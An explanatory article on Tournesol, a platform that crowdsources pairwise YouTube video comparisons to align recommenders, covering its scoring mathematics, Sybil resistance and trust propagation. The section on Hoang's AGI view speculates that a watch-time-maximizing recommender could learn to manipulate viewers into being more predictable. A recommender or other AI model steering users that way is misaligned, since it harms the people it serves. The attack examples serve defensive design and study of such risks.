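# Tournesol: a collaborative platform for aligning recommender algorithms

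## What Tournesol is and why its founders treat recommenders as an AI safety problem

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is a nonprofit association in Switzerland that runs a free, open-source website where people judge YouTube videos. Visitors see a list of recommended videos, each with a score that Tournesol computes from its users' judgments. Anyone with an account can contribute by picking two videos they have watched and moving a slider toward the one they think should be recommended more widely. The project's white paper, *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), lists nine optional criteria for comparing the same pair, such as "reliable and not misleading" and "encourages better habits". Contributors can keep their ratings private, and they cannot see how others voted while they compare, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*.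 Tournesol also offers a browser extension that shows its recommendations on YouTube's home page, even to people without an account.

### Recommenders and what it means to align one

A recommender is an algorithm that chooses which content to show each user. On YouTube, it fills the home page and the "up next" panel beside a video. According to Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021), when YouTube began building its system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed them on one large trends page. A person who mostly watched cooking videos would find the latest sports and music clips there. Few people watched the videos on that page, and most views came from searches or links people shared outside YouTube. The later system chooses videos for each viewer, using the video now playing and others likely to interest that person.

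A recommender chooses videos by maximizing some quantity, called its objective function. Watch time and clicks are easy for a company to measure, but they are poor guides to what people want. Someone may watch angry political clips for two hours and wish the next morning that the site had offered something else, yet a recommender that maximizes watch time would count those hours as a success. Recommender alignment means making the algorithm promote what people would endorse on reflection instead of what holds their attention. Hoang and colleagues use the word "volitions" for the preferences people would prefer to have. They expect many ratings on their own platform to fall short of that standard, because contributors will not always think through the effects of showing a video to millions.

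### How the project began

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who runs the YouTube channel Science4All, worked on the security of AI algorithms at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He told VentureBeat that Tournesol grew out of five years of discussions with EPFL colleagues about the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms. He and a few friends then spent a year building the platform in their spare time.

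The Tournesol website was open by January 2021 at the latest. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, places the launch in the month before the post, and Hoang linked to the post on 25 February 2021 in *Google's ethics is alarming*. The founders created the Tournesol Association in April 2021 to support the website.

Some version of the white paper was already circulating in February, since the LessWrong post directs readers to it. The version with statistics from 27 May 2021 lists 16 authors. Fifteen give the Tournesol Association as an affiliation and six give EPFL.

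That author list is not a list of founders. VentureBeat calls Hoang "one of the cofounders" and names no others. SICT Doctoral School's biography, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, describes him as "Co-founder of Tournesol.app" and also names no others. VentureBeat credits a team at EPFL with the launch. This fits the careers of those involved better than it fits Hoang's account of a spare-time project among friends.

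### The argument from data

Recommenders shape what billions of people see, and they learn how to do it from data. Hoang and colleagues reason that whoever controls the data can therefore control the algorithm, so anyone who wants safe algorithms must first collect a large, secure and trustworthy database of human judgments.

The evidence for recommenders' reach is mostly about YouTube. The white paper's main figure, which YouTube supplied, is that recommendations accounted for 70% of the billion hours people watched each day in 2019. This measures how viewers arrived at a video, not what they would have watched otherwise or whether the video changed their minds. Some cases suggest that the algorithm can bring a video to people well beyond its existing audience. VentureBeat describes a 2019 analysis by Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google computer scientist, of a video by the broadcaster Russia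 Today about the Mueller report, the US government's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The video contained false claims and had only 50,000 views, yet YouTube recommended it over hundreds of more popular videos from independent outlets.

Effects on attitudes are harder to establish. *Is the YouTube algorithm radicalizing you?*, a 2021 forum post about a video by the YouTuber Jordan Harrod, describes studies that disagreed on whether YouTube radicalizes its viewers and that had weaknesses in common. Experiments have since given clearer evidence. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day field experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers' software moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes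 up or down the feed. Users' feelings toward the opposing party shifted by a little more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed real YouTube videos to nearly 9,000 people on a site built to resemble YouTube, and gave some of them politically slanted recommendations. The slant had little effect on participants' policy views. Ranking can evidently change feelings within days, but these experiments don't support the idea that a recommender can quickly reshape people's opinions. They were too short to show what years of exposure might do.

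Recommenders learn from data, which exposes them to data poisoning, the corruption of an algorithm by misleading data. A language model that learns from discriminatory text, for example, will tend to repeat it. Similarly, if a recommender treats views and likes as signs of quality, enough fake accounts can make it promote a bad video. Fake accounts are plentiful, and Hoang and colleagues note that Facebook removed about 6 billion of them in one year. They conclude that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data.

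Byzantine-resilient algorithms offer a partial defense. They limit how much a minority of participants can damage the result, however those participants behave. Suppose seven honest users rate a video 70 out of 100 and three attackers rate it 0. The average falls to 49, but the median, the middle value when the ratings are put in order, remains 70. If the attackers use eight accounts against the same seven users, the median drops to 0. Hoang and colleagues write that no algorithmic trick can protect against a majority of malicious sources, which is why they emphasize knowing who supplied the data.

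Still, whoever controls the data controls only part of a recommender. The company chooses the objective and can also act on videos directly. Harrod noted that YouTube cut the reach of radicalizing content largely by removing the videos. Hoang told VentureBeat that even when nobody is manipulating them, recommenders tend to favor sensationalist and divisive content because it keeps people watching. Clean data would not fix that problem if the company kept maximizing watch time.

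The white paper's boldest claim is that "there can currently be no safe learning algorithm". Hoang and colleagues argue that trustworthy ethical algorithms must learn from large, secure datasets of human ethical judgments, and that, to the best of their knowledge, no such dataset existed in 2021.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. A program that learns to read postcodes from a checked set of images is a learning algorithm, but it needs no ethical judgments. The authors also don't define safety in a way that separates a tolerable weakness from a disqualifying one, although the research on Byzantine resilience they rely on treats protection as a matter of degree. A strict reading would rule out even Tournesol, because the authors describe its email check against fake accounts as "highly imperfect" and acknowledge that the theorem behind their scoring method does not quite apply to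 the platform.

The claim is much easier to defend if it covers only systems that choose what billions of people see and that learn from whatever strangers upload. Attackers have a motive to manipulate these systems and a way to do it, and outsiders cannot audit the result. The white paper does not estimate how often attackers succeed. Its premise about missing data is also dated, because AI companies have since collected large sets of human comparisons to train their chatbots, though most of these are private and few outsiders can inspect how the companies gathered them.

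A secure database would be at most a first step. Hoang and colleagues say it is unclear how best to use theirs to align a recommender, particularly one that must suit each user and withstand Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. They call this perhaps the most challenging problem Tournesol raises. A company would also have to adopt the scores, and Hoang told VentureBeat that persuading large information companies to do so would be "a huge challenge".

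### Is short-term alignment the top priority?

Before the platform opened, Hoang argued that short-term AI alignment should be the greatest priority of all. By short-term alignment he meant aligning systems already in use, above all YouTube's recommender. He made this broader case in February 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good with limited resources. He addressed both readers who worried about future superhuman machines and readers who did not.

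Hoang reasoned that most good causes depend on information, and that algorithms now control much of its flow. In public health, for example, the World Health Organization had reported 140,000 deaths from measles in 2018, despite an effective vaccine. If better information could have prevented even a tenth of these deaths, it would have saved 14,000 lives in one year. An aligned recommender might also draw attention to industrial farming or encourage people to reason more carefully about evidence. Hoang expected present-day problems to serve as practice for long-term AI safety and to attract scientists and officials who would dismiss talk of machines in the distant future.

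Commenters objected that he had listed benefits without comparing the cause with any other. Two asked for an assessment of scale, tractability and neglectedness, the three tests that effective altruists commonly use to rank causes. One thought targeted advertising would probably do more for animals than an aligned recommender, and doubted that even advertising could match campaigns aimed at companies. Another questioned whether this was alignment at all, because supporters of any ideology could say an aligned recommender would spread their views, and the average meat-eater probably does not want videos about animal suffering.

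Hoang, posting as len.hoang.lnh, replied that the problem is at least as large as any other cause because recommenders influence all of them, and that both universities and industry neglect it. He found tractability harder to estimate. He considered a near-perfect recommender "technically way out of reach" but thought many small changes could help a great deal. As evidence of influence, he cited an experiment in which Facebook removed some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's. After a week, people's own posts had shifted in the same direction as their feeds. The experiment measured what people wrote and did not directly measure their beliefs.

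The reply does not supply the missing comparison. A problem can affect every cause and still be a poor place to spend the next dollar or hour of work if little can be done about it. Commenting on someone else's forum post as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang argued that aligning recommenders might be even harder than aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, because content creators adapt to every change in a recommender and its designers must get the objective right without an AGI to help them. He saw this as a reason to use recommenders as a training ground. But the difficulty also leaves little support for his claim that recommenders should come before every other cause, though the more modest claim that they had received too little attention holds up well.

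### Could YouTube's algorithm become a general intelligence?

Hoang also held the more unusual view that the recommender might itself become an AGI. *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* reports that he gave this a high probability within about ten years. The post's writer, who was less confident than Hoang, gave three reasons to take it seriously. Better recommendations are very profitable, so YouTube has an incentive to keep improving the model. The algorithm has access to an enormous record of human behavior, with 500 hours of new video arriving every minute. Google, which owns YouTube, can pay for larger models if size is all that general intelligence requires.

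The post compares the danger to the Predict-O-Matic, an imagined machine that answers questions about the future and may learn to make its own predictions come true. A recommender that maximizes watch time could likewise learn to make people easier to predict. For example, polarizing videos might lead viewers to seek out more of them. The writer concedes that a recommendation is a weaker form of influence than advice to a head of state, but recommendations reach about two billion people.

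Hoang's own defense drew on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's capability and its goals can vary independently. For example, a machine built only to make paperclips could in principle be extremely intelligent. Writing as len.hoang.lnh, he argued that readers should therefore not judge an algorithm's potential by the simplicity of its task. He added that recommenders seemed to be the most sophisticated maximizers of the day, with more money and computing power behind them than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The orthogonality thesis allows that a recommender could be generally intelligent, but it doesn't make it likely that training on watch time would produce one.

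Cost was a central objection in the comments on the LessWrong post. One commenter noted that GPT-3 cost roughly 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words), while a YouTuber earned 1 to 3 cents per ad view, and that a dangerous AI would probably need to be far larger than GPT-3. If running costs were already close to revenue, a model a hundred times bigger would break even only if revenue rose about thirtyfold. The post's writer replied that the comparison should use YouTube's income, not the YouTubers', and that better recommendations might raise it fairly smoothly by getting people to see more ads. The commenter became less sure of the argument after writing it out.

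The same commenter added, and the writer agreed, that YouTube was not trying to build an AGI and that some other rich company that was trying would build one long before YouTube did.

In *Pathways*, a September 2021 LessWrong post about Google's plans for a general-purpose AI system, Hoang asked readers for their probabilities and entered his own. He gave 40% to human-level AI by 2025 and 99% to the claim that a recommendation algorithm can become an AGI. Of the twelve answers to the second question, seven were 15% or less and five were 95% or more. Part of the gap may come from the word "can", which some readers could take as a question about possibility in principle and others as a forecast. One skeptic replied that a system working with video titles and viewing statistics is not rewarded for planning in the physical world until it is already generally intelligent. The skeptic added that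 engineers who only want better recommendations will stop adding resources once the improvements level off.

As of late 2026, the skeptics' forecast looks much more accurate. The most capable AI systems are general-purpose models that laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out to build, and none of them developed from a video recommender. Hoang's ten years run until about 2031, but the route he described now seems improbable. A general model could still end up choosing YouTube's videos, since Google owns YouTube and makes one of the leading general models. That model's abilities would not have come from recommending videos, but the questions about its objective and its reach would be much the same.

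Hoang argued publicly for Tournesol on other grounds. In an interview with VentureBeat around March 2022, he cited disinformation campaigns, addictive content and the lack of outside audits. The white paper mentions existential risk once in its argument, as the last item in a long list of concerns about algorithms that begins with cyberbullying.

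## How one person's video comparisons become scores

Tournesol first scores each contributor's videos separately. It takes one person's comparisons and infers an individual score for every video that person has compared.

### Why Tournesol asks for comparisons

Most websites ask people to rate one item at a time, for example by giving it three stars out of five. In the white paper, Hoang and colleagues worried that contributors would overuse the ends of such a scale and that two people would mean different things by the same number. A math video reviewed only by very rigorous people could get a lower reliability score than a video on another topic with less demanding reviewers. Comparing two videos reduces this problem because a strict reviewer is strict about both.

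Contributors can use the slider differently even when they compare similar videos. In the white paper's data, one contributor kept it near the middle, while another pushed it toward the ends. Tournesol therefore still has to put different people's scores on one scale.

Comparisons also take more effort, since the contributor has to keep two videos in mind. It is easy to mark a video that denies climate change as harmful, but harder to decide which of two good explanations of climate change more people should see. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), who describe the software behind Tournesol's scores in *Solidago*, accept that the extra effort probably drives some users away. They hope the judgments will be more thoughtful as a result, but leave to future work how to tell thoughtful judgments from instinctive ones in Tournesol's data.

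Another drawback is that comparisons have to connect. If someone compares A with B and C with D, those answers don't show whether A is better than C. The white paper's 2021 map of all the comparisons on the site shows a dense center and many videos with only weak links to the rest. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proposes combining ratings with comparisons by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item.

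### The slider and the criteria

In 2021 the slider ran from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right video is far better). It now has 21 positions, from −10 to 10. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes 21 as a compromise between allowing finer answers and keeping the choice manageable for users. The 2021 site also let contributors rate their confidence from 0 to 3, and it recorded response times and slider movements to help researchers identify careful judgments.

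By default, contributors are asked only which video "should be largely recommended". The other nine criteria are optional because the founders feared that more questions would overwhelm newcomers.

| Optional criterion | What a high score should mean |
|---|---|
| Reliable and not misleading | Nearly all viewers come away with a more accurate picture of the world |
| Important and actionable | The video covers something with major consequences and proposes effective steps |
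| Engaging and thought-provoking | It attracts a wide audience and makes people curious or ready to question their beliefs |
| Encourages better habits | It motivates viewers to improve themselves |
| Clear and pedagogical | It helps viewers follow the reasoning to its conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | A very large audience can understand it |
| Diversity and inclusion | It celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups |
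| Resilience to backfiring risks | Viewers of all kinds are unlikely to misunderstand it |
| Entertaining and relaxing | It entertains viewers and helps them relax |

Tournesol computes scores for each criterion separately. In the 2021 data, Hoang and colleagues found only weak correlations between most criteria. However, videos that scored well on reliability also tended to score well on clarity and on resilience to backfiring, and those that scored well on "important and actionable" tended to score well on "encourages better habits". The correlations were weaker among the top 10% of videos. Hoang and colleagues expected most contributors to judge by the criteria's names without reading the full descriptions, so some of the overlap may come from how people understood the names.

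### Why the original Bradley-Terry model failed

The Bradley-Terry model turns "A beats B" judgments into scores, on the assumption that the chance of preferring one video to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If t is the first video's score minus the second's, the chance that the contributor prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(−t)). That chance is 50% when t = 0 and 73% when t = 1, so at t = 1 the first video is about 2.7 times as likely to win as to lose.

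The software finds the scores by minimizing a loss, a number that gets smaller as the scores fit the answers better. The white paper's loss for each comparison was ln(1 + exp(tr)), where r is the slider position rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

The white paper's text and formula use opposite signs for r. In the text, r = 1 means the first video is better, but in the formula, r = 1 gives the smallest loss when the first video scores far below the second. In *Solidago*, Hoang and colleagues state the convention that fits the formula, in which a negative r favors the first video and a positive r favors the second.

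The bigger problem was how the model handled answers at or near the middle of the slider. Bradley and Terry designed it for wins and losses, with nothing in between. When a contributor judges two videos equally good (r = 0), the loss is ln 2 whatever the scores are, so the answer has no effect. With a slight preference for the first video (r = −0.1), the loss keeps falling as that video's lead grows, so the scores move apart without limit unless another part of the calculation restrains them. The white paper pointed out the problem with middle answers and called for a better model.

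### The generalized model

Fageot and colleagues developed a family of models that can handle answers of any strength. To build one, a designer only has to specify the root law, which is the distribution of answers people would give if two videos were equally good. When the scores differ, the model makes answers that favor the higher-scoring video more likely, and the effect grows exponentially with the gap.

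Tournesol uses a uniform root law, under which every slider position is equally likely when two videos are equally good. The loss for each comparison is then

ln(sinh(θ)/θ) + rθ/10

Here θ is the first video's score minus the second's, r runs from −10 to 10, and sinh(θ) is (exp(θ) − exp(−θ))/2. The first term is smallest when the scores are equal and grows as they move apart. The second term falls as the preferred video's score rises relative to the other's, and it falls faster when the preference is stronger. The loss is lowest at the score difference for which the model's average answer equals the contributor's. For a middle answer (r = 0), the second term is zero, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, as the contributor intended.

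The uniform root law is a questionable model of how people compare videos. Someone comparing two equally good videos would probably leave the slider near the middle more often than at either end. Fageot and colleagues also describe a root law that peaks in the middle. Under that law, a preference of 1 out of 10 would imply a gap of about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 under the uniform law. They leave open how the choice of root law affects scores in general.

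The software then adds a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing any comparisons. The prior has a weight of 0.02, so the software adds 0.01 times the square of each video's score to the total loss. This is equivalent to assuming that scores are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 7. The prior makes the loss bowl-shaped, so there is always exactly one solution, and standard methods find it quickly. Without the prior, adding 3 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, because the rest of the loss depends only on the differences between scores.

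Hoang and colleagues chose the weight by looking at how Tournesol's scores spread out under different values. At 0.2, only videos with many comparisons could reach very high or very low scores. They worried that at 0.002, a single comparison might give a video an extreme score. They judged which distribution looked reasonable, but did not test which scores were most accurate.

### An example with two videos

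Suppose a contributor has made only one comparison, with video A on the left and video B on the right.

| Answer | Gap without the prior | Gap with the prior | Scores with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (0) | 0 | 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Half-strength for A (−5) | 1.80 | 1.71 | A 0.86, B −0.86 |
| Full-strength for A (−10) | No limit | 10 | A 5, B −5 |

Without the prior, the best gap θ solves coth(θ) − 1/θ = s, where s is the strength of the preference as a fraction of the maximum and coth(θ) is cosh(θ)/sinh(θ). A half-strength preference (s = 0.5) gives a gap of about 1.80. A full-strength preference (s = 1) gives no finite gap, because the left side approaches 1 as θ grows but never reaches it. The prior adds 0.01θ to the left side, which lowers the half-strength gap to 1.71 and makes the full-strength gap 10.

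Doubling the strength of the preference therefore makes the gap almost six times as large. The gap at full strength also depends heavily on the weight of the prior. It would be about 3 with a weight of 0.2 and about 32 with a weight of 0.002. If someone always pushes the slider to the end, the size of the gaps between their scores therefore reflects Tournesol's settings as much as their opinion.

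### What a stronger preference does to a score

Fageot and colleagues proved that their models are monotone. If a contributor moves the slider further toward a video and changes nothing else, that video's individual score goes up.

The guarantee doesn't cover every new win. Suppose a contributor gives A a full-strength win over C, and C a full-strength win over B. The scores are then about 7.1 for A, 0 for C and −7.1 for B. If the contributor then compares A with B and prefers A at half strength, A's score drops to about 2.7, even though A won, because the new answer implies a much smaller gap than the earlier ones did. This correction is sensible, but it could surprise someone who expects every win to raise the winner's score. A new win at full strength cannot lower the winner's score.

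The same paper proves that one comparison can have only a limited effect on the scores, which matters because people misclick. With Tournesol's settings, the limit is loose. The theorem allows the whole set of scores to move by a distance of about 283, while the full-strength comparison in the two-video example moves it by about 7.

### How Tournesol estimates uncertainty

A score based on one comparison deserves less confidence than one based on twenty. To measure that confidence, the software raises and lowers one video's score, holding the others fixed, until the loss from the comparisons (excluding the prior) has risen by 1. The contributor's answers are then about 2.7 times less likely than under the original scores.

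The upward and downward margins can differ. After the half-strength preference for A, A's score of 0.86 has a margin of about 2.6 below and 4.5 above. After the full-strength preference, A's score of 5 has a margin of about 6.3 below, and the software records the margin above as infinite because an answer at the end of the slider is compatible with any larger gap. Tournesol gives uncertain scores less influence when it combines contributors' scores.

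### Predicting scores for unseen videos

The generalized Bradley-Terry model accepts more kinds of answers, but it cannot predict what a contributor would think of a new video. It gives a score of zero to any video the contributor has never compared, even one from a channel that person consistently prefers. A model that used descriptions of the videos could predict better, but it might no longer be monotone.

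*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how preferring a video can lower its score. Suppose a model scores videos by multiplying a single feature by a learned weight. Video A has 1 unit of the feature and video B has 2. If a contributor prefers A, the model can put A ahead only by making the weight negative. With a weight of −1, A scores −1 and B scores −2. A leads B, but it ranks behind any video that lacks the feature, since such a video scores 0. A contributor who sees this happen might reasonably start giving tactical answers instead of honest ones.

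Some models provably generalize and remain monotone. One such model gives each video a score that combines a channel score with a score specific to the video. If video A beats a video from another channel, A's channel score rises, which also raises the scores of other videos on A's channel, but A's own score never falls because of the win. This model belongs to a larger class called diffusion embeddings, in which a comparison acts like a pump that moves heat from the losing video to the winner, and the heat then spreads to similar videos.

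Descriptions chosen at random often break the guarantee, especially when there are many videos and few features. Adding a separate score for each video helps considerably. In simulations with 20 items, the channel model needed far fewer comparisons than the standard one to reach the same accuracy. But the simulated data came from a model in which channels mattered, so they can't show how much channels would help with real contributors.

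### Training language models on comparisons

Developers also use Bradley-Terry losses to train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six versions of Meta's Llama models with direct preference optimization, a common method of this kind. They measured the scores of the preferred and rejected answers before and after each training step. The preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's sometimes rose.

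They also proved a weaker guarantee for many such methods. Once training has settled at a suitable minimum of the loss, adding a new, clear preference with a tiny weight does not shrink the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. Both answers can still become less likely, in which case other answers must become more likely, including some that nobody has judged.

The guarantee that the preferred answer's own score rises relies on a condition that involves every possible answer to the prompt. Because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, the authors consider this guarantee highly unlikely to hold for language models. Developers who train on comparisons should therefore check whether preferred answers become more likely, not only whether the gap between preferred and rejected answers grows. The experiments tracked scores during training but did not test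 whether the finished models gave worse answers.

### What Tournesol uses

Tournesol has used the generalized Bradley-Terry model as part of Solidago since September 2023. It does not appear to have deployed any of the models that predict scores for unseen videos. *Preference learning*, Tournesol's documentation for this step of the software, lists only models with a uniform root law and a prior standard deviation of 7. The software can take descriptions of videos as input, but none of the listed models is designed to generalize from them.

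In *Solidago*, Hoang and colleagues write that, for security reasons, contributors influence only the scores of videos they have compared. The channel model would relax that restriction by letting one comparison change the scores of every video on a channel, so an attacker could affect many more videos with the same effort.

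## How Tournesol decides whose votes count and combines them

Individual scores record what each contributor thinks. Tournesol has to merge these scores into one global score per video to recommend videos to the public, even though anyone can open an account and some people have reasons to cheat.

The simplest way to cheat is a Sybil attack, in which one person gains influence by creating many fake accounts. Real people can also vote in bad faith. A voting rule is Byzantine resilient if it limits the damage a hostile minority can do, and strategyproof if contributors gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. An average is not strategyproof. Suppose three people score a video 40, 50 and 60. If the third person reports 100 instead, the average rises from 50 to about 63, but the median stays at 50.

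### The 2021 method

Tournesol's first algorithm followed Licchavi, a framework that learns each person's preferences and a shared result at the same time. To the loss that fits the comparisons, Hoang and colleagues added two terms:

λ Σ w|θ − ρ| + νλ Σ ρ²

Here θ is a contributor's score for a video, ρ is the video's global score and w is the contributor's weight. The first term pulls the two scores together. Because it uses the distance between them rather than its square, the pull is equally strong however far apart they are, so exaggerating brings no extra influence. The white paper calls this principle "one voter, one unit force". The second term pulls every global score toward zero, so one or two people cannot move a score far. As more people rate a video, this second term matters less and the global score approaches the median.

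A contributor who had compared a video R times received a weight of R/(3 + R), so three comparisons gave half the maximum weight and nine gave 75%. With λ and ν both set to 1, as they were in 2021, a lone contributor with three comparisons could raise a video's global score to at most 0.25.

The principle comes from research on the geometric median, which extends the median to votes made of several numbers. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that even when all voters pull equally hard, a voter can still gain by misreporting the direction of their pull. When there are many voters, the possible gain has a limit that depends on how their opinions are spread.

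Licchavi's strategyproofness theorem does not quite apply to Tournesol, mainly because it covers systems that ask about each item separately, whereas Tournesol asks people to compare two videos. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged this gap but still expected "a reasonable amount" of strategyproofness, and they left the question to later research.

### Who counts as a real person

Tournesol later replaced this method with Solidago, which begins by estimating how likely each account is to belong to a real, single person.

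The main evidence is an email address from a domain where it would be hard to create many fake accounts. The association keeps a list of these domains, which in 2021 included epfl.ch, who.int (the World Health Organization) and rsf.org (Reporters Without Borders). It left out gmail.com and personal domains, whose owners can create as many addresses as they like. Hoang and colleagues conceded that this rule excluded most potential contributors and still could not guarantee keeping out every fake account.

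Other people can qualify through vouches, which are statements by users that another account belongs to a real person with no other account. Under the 2021 scheme, an account became certified once it had enough vouches from users with vouching power. Solidago instead uses an algorithm called LipschiTrust to give every account a trust score from 0 to 1.

Accounts with a verified address at a trusted domain start with some trust, and all others start with none. The starting value is 1 in *Solidago*, but 0.8 in Tournesol's *Pipeline*, the documentation of the software's default settings. Each account then passes trust to the accounts it vouches for. If an account with trust t vouches for k others, each of them receives

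0.8 × t/(k + 5)

The 5 is the "sink", which works like five extra vouches that go to nobody. Without it, someone who vouched for a single friend would give that friend as much trust as another user spreads over twenty people. The 0.8 is the decay, which reduces trust with each step away from a verified address. The software repeats the calculation until the scores settle, and it caps each score at 1.

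A verified user with trust 0.8 who vouches for one newcomer gives that person about 0.11 trust. A newcomer without a trusted address needs ten such vouches to reach full trust, while a verified user needs two.

The decay also limits the damage from a bad vouch. A user can pass on at most 0.8 of their trust, the recipients can pass on at most 0.8 of that, and so on. The sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … is 4, so a user's vouches can change the total trust on the platform by at most four times that user's own trust. An attacker can get fairly close to this limit. If someone hijacks one verified account with trust 0.8 and uses it to vouch for 100 fake accounts, which all vouch for one another, the fake accounts end up with a total trust of about 2.6, against a limit of 3.2.

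### From trust to voting rights

Each account has a trust score, and for each video it rates it also has a voting right, which is the weight of the contributor's opinion in that video's global score. If voting rights equaled trust scores, people without a trusted address or any vouches would have no say, so Solidago gives less trusted accounts some extra weight. The total extra weight on a video cannot exceed 2 plus 10% of the total trust of the people who rated it. Solidago distributes this weight by raising the lowest voting rights to a common minimum of at most 1.

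This rule gives untrusted accounts a lot of weight on a video with few ratings. If one fully trusted person and two untrusted accounts rate a video, the limit is 2.1, so both untrusted accounts get a full vote. But when many untrusted accounts rate the same video, they have to share the extra weight. In the following examples, everyone rates publicly and the trusted contributors have a trust score of 1.

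| Who rates the video | Weight of each fake | Weight of all fakes | Fakes' share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trusted contributors, 100 fakes | 0.023 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 100 trusted contributors, 100 fakes | 0.12 | 12 | 11% |
| 3 trusted contributors, 100 fakes with vouches from the hijacked account | 0.051 | 5.1 | 63% |

Making more fake accounts would not help the attacker in the first two cases, because their total weight is fixed. Stealing one verified account would more than double the fakes' weight on the thinly rated video and give them a majority. The rule is also slightly weaker at the documented starting trust of 0.8. Three verified contributors without vouches would then have a combined weight of 2.4 against 2.24 for the fakes, whose share would rise to 48%.

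Tournesol gives private ratings half the weight of public ones. Outsiders cannot inspect private ratings, which is a reason to count them less. But Tournesol offers the private option because some judgments are dangerous to make in public, so the lower weight reduces the influence of people who have good reason to hide their views.

### Putting contributors on one scale

Voting rights determine how much each opinion counts, but contributors' scores are still on different scales. One contributor's scores may run from −1 to 1 and another's from −8 to 8.

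Stretching everyone's scores to the same range would not solve the problem, because people watch different videos. Suppose Ann rates only excellent videos and Ben rates mostly poor ones. If both scales ran from 0 to 1, Ann's least favorite video would get 0 despite being excellent, and Ben's favorite would get 1 despite being mediocre. The mediocre video would score higher even if Ann and Ben agreed on every video. No method that normalizes each person's scores separately and then takes the median can reliably recover opinions that everyone shares when each person rates only a few videos.

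Solidago uses an algorithm called Mehestan, which compares people through the videos they have both rated. Suppose Ann scores video A at 1 and video C at 4, while Ben scores them 0 and 6. Ann's gap is 3 and Ben's is 6, so halving Ben's scores and adding 1 matches them to Ann's. With many contributors, the software combines such estimates while limiting each person's influence. Up to 100 active contributors serve as the reference group, and the software fits everyone else to their scale.

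The next step sets the zero point of the scores. In the white paper's data, contributors seemed to rate mostly videos they considered especially worth recommending, so a video with a below-average score may still be good. Solidago therefore applies a presumption of quality, shifting the scores so that only about 15% fall below zero. It then adjusts the spread so that about 90% of scores lie within one unit of the middle.

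### Combining the scores

The median resists extreme votes when many people vote, but most videos get few votes. Calicarpa's *Secure stats*, a set of slides on Tournesol's methods, notes that if a malicious voter is the only one to score a video, the median is that voter's score. Solidago deals with this by pulling every global score toward zero, as the 2021 method did.

It also replaces the median with a 20% quantile, the value that 20% of the vote falls below. Leaving out the adjustment for uncertain scores, the global score m is the value that minimizes

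m²/(2L) + Σ w × d

Here L is 0.1 and w is a contributor's voting right. If the contributor's score x is below m, then d = m − x. If x is above m, then d = (x − m)/4. Votes below m therefore get four times the weight of votes above it, and the two sides balance when 20% of the vote is below m and 80% is above it. The formula in *Solidago* appears to reverse these two weights. As printed, it would give an 80% quantile, which contradicts the setting of 0.2 in Tournesol's documentation.

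A low quantile favors videos that almost everyone likes. Suppose a large group of contributors all score video A at 0.6. For video B, 70% give 1.5 and 30% give −1. B has the higher average (0.75) and the higher median (1.5), but its 20% quantile is −1, so A ranks first. However, any group with more than about 20% of the vote can keep a video's score low.

Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections to posts, measures agreement differently. Its algorithm uses past ratings to place raters and notes on a hidden scale that tends to reflect political differences. It then discounts support for a note from people on the note's own side, and shows the note if enough support remains. Tournesol does not estimate people's viewpoints, so objections from 30% of the vote give a video a low score whether the objectors belong to one political camp or have nothing in common. Objections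 from a camp with only 5% of the vote barely affect the score, whereas Community Notes can withhold a note because such a camp rejects it.

The pull toward zero gives Solidago its Lipschitz resilience, which guarantees that each unit of voting right can move the result by at most L, set at 0.1. If the scaling stays fixed, the 100 fakes in the first example can move a video's score by at most 0.23. Tournesol converts a score m to 100m/√(1 + m²) to display it on a scale from −100 to 100, so a displayed score of 0 could move by up to about 22 points.

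The worst case is an attack that lowers the score. High votes have only a quarter of the effect of low ones, so the same fake accounts could raise a score from 0 to about 6. Solidago is therefore much better at stopping people from promoting a bad video than from burying a good one. The real limits are somewhat looser because fake accounts can also affect the scaling. Each scaling step limits this effect to 0.1 per unit of voting right, but these effects add to the 0.23.

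Honest contributors face the same limits. If ten fully trusted people all consider a video superb, its displayed score cannot exceed about 24. It takes 40 of them to raise the underlying score to 1, which Tournesol displays as 71. A high global score therefore partly reflects how many people have rated the video.

Contributors gain little by misreporting at this stage, since one whose score is far above the global score already has as much influence as the rules allow. In May 2024, however, Tournesol's developers changed the quantile calculation to use an asymmetric Huber loss, which weakens a vote's influence as the global score gets close to it. A contributor who roughly agrees with the global score could therefore gain a little influence by exaggerating.

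### Testing the system on simulated users

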